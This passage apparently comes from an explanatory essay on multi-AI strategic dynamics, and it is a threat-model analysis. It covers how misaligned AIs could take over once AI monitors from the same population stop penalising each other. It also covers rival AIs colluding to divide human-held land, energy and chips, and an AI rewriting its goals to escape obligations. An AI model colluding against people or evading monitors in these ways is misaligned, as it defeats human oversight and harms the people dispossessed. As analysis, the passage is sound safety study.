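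Some very unequal biological partners have stayed together, such as cells and the mitochondria that supply most of their energy. Mohseni thinks such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work. Laws might protect humans for longer, but someone has to enforce them. If humans no longer can, enforcement must come from another AI, whose own goals then matter, or from a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

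Competition among AIs could also reduce any concern they start with for humans. Suppose that aligned AIs leave humans 10% of their resources, misaligned AIs leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. The misaligned AIs spread unless they expect to lose more than 10% in penalties. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, and they die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, the misaligned monitors don't penalize other misaligned AIs. In this example, once misaligned AIs make up more than a third of the population, the expected penalty falls below 10% and they take over.

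### When AIs divide what humans hold

AIs that distrust each other can still cooperate against a weaker party. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* compares them to rival colonial powers. A local tribe offers to help one power cheat the other in return for protection. But the two powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and they have other business to settle. Each learns of the tribe's scheme, and the power that would be cheated makes a better offer than the tribe can. The two powers divide the territory, even though each dislikes the other more than it dislikes the tribe.

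The argument requires the AIs to communicate with each other much better than they do with humans, but not to be loyal to each other. Such communication seems likely if they can inspect each other's programs or agree on a joint successor. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* cites a version of this outcome from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading American AI may join with its Chinese rival and split the world.

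Complementary demands would make such a division more attractive. Suppose humans hold one unit each of goods X and Y, and A and B have opposite tastes, as in the earlier two-good example. If A and B dispossess the humans, A can take X and B can take Y. If they had identical tastes, each would gain much less, and they might quarrel over the split. So the differences that keep AIs from fighting each other can also help them agree on how to share what they take from someone else. In the three-agent example, different tastes protected C because C held something that A and B hardly wanted. But humans hold land, energy and chips, which AIs with very different goals could all use.

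A more hopeful view is that humans could find allies among the AIs. A reader's reply in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* holds that misaligned AIs have little in common, whereas AIs that partly share human values would naturally form a coalition around humanity. The misaligned AIs might then form another to oppose it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly note that small states often have influence through alliances.

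Polborn and Polborn's model shows that an alliance can be dangerous for its weakest member. Suppose that humans have 20% of all power, B has 35% and A has 45%, that everyone wants the same prize, and that strength is quite decisive ($\alpha = 5$). At peace, humans get 20% of the prize. If they help B defeat A, B will probably turn on them afterwards, and they can expect only about 4%, so they should refuse to start such a war. But if B attacks A anyway, humans can expect less than 3% by staying out, so they join B. Because B can foresee this, it has good reason to attack.

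Humans would be safer with an ally whose wants differed from their own. If B had little use for what humans own, or cared even slightly about humans, it would have less reason to turn on them after winning. Humans would also need to offer B something it could not easily get elsewhere, such as control of chip factories. They might not act together, however. According to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, people may distrust each other's use of AI as much as they distrust the AIs, and the strategy of playing AIs against each other is hard to analyse formally.

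### Goods that many parties value a little

Human welfare might depend on many AIs that each care about it slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) studies such goods, which many parties want to exist for moral reasons but no one values enough to provide alone. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, each chooses the simulations. If they all agree to create civilisations, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much as their one galaxy of simulations, and so is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

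This kind of bargain works even when everyone's wants are insatiable, which is when ordinary trade between parties with different values often helps least. But it needs many participants. Suppose ten AIs each value human flourishing a fifth as much as their own projects. If all ten devote their resources to it, each gets 10 × 0.2 = 2, compared with 1 from pursuing its own project. If they value it only a twentieth as much, each gets 0.5, and the agreement isn't worth making. In a world with a handful of powerful AIs, such bargains would therefore support only goods that the AIs value quite highly.

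Each AI would also prefer to leave contributing to the others. If nine of the ten contribute, the tenth gets 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 from their contributions and 1 from its own project. That total of 2.8 is more than the 2 it would get by contributing too. When all ten reason this way, nobody contributes and each gets 1. Mohseni finds the same problem among AIs that care about humans to different degrees. An AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. If givers also grow more slowly than the rest, the human share shrinks, so a single well-aligned AI is not enough.

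Punishing an AI that breaks a treaty creates a similar difficulty. All the peaceful AIs benefit from the punishment, but each would rather let another take on the burden, so when there are many, each may wait for someone else to act. When there are only two parties, the victim has an obvious reason to respond.

Forethought had hoped that advanced AIs could solve the problem with voluntary contracts, but found this surprisingly hard. An agent could rewrite its goals so that it no longer valued the shared good, and then truthfully say that it had no reason to pay. Cooperation can also expose a group to extortion, because someone could threaten to create something that all its members dislike.

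Spreading power widely doesn't always help, either. Suppose an AI wants ten power stations for its own project and would spend any others on a good that all AIs value. One such AI with a thousand stations would spend 990 on the shared good, while a hundred such AIs with ten each would spend none. If agents instead always devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods, as people today often seem to do, neither coordination nor a wider spread of power changes how much they spend on those goods.

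With those reservations, Forethought tentatively favours spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax everyone for goods they vote for. It warns against having millions of independent powers and no way to make any of them contribute. Powerful AIs with no common government would be in much the same position, and any tax would depend on a treaty that each had reason to keep.
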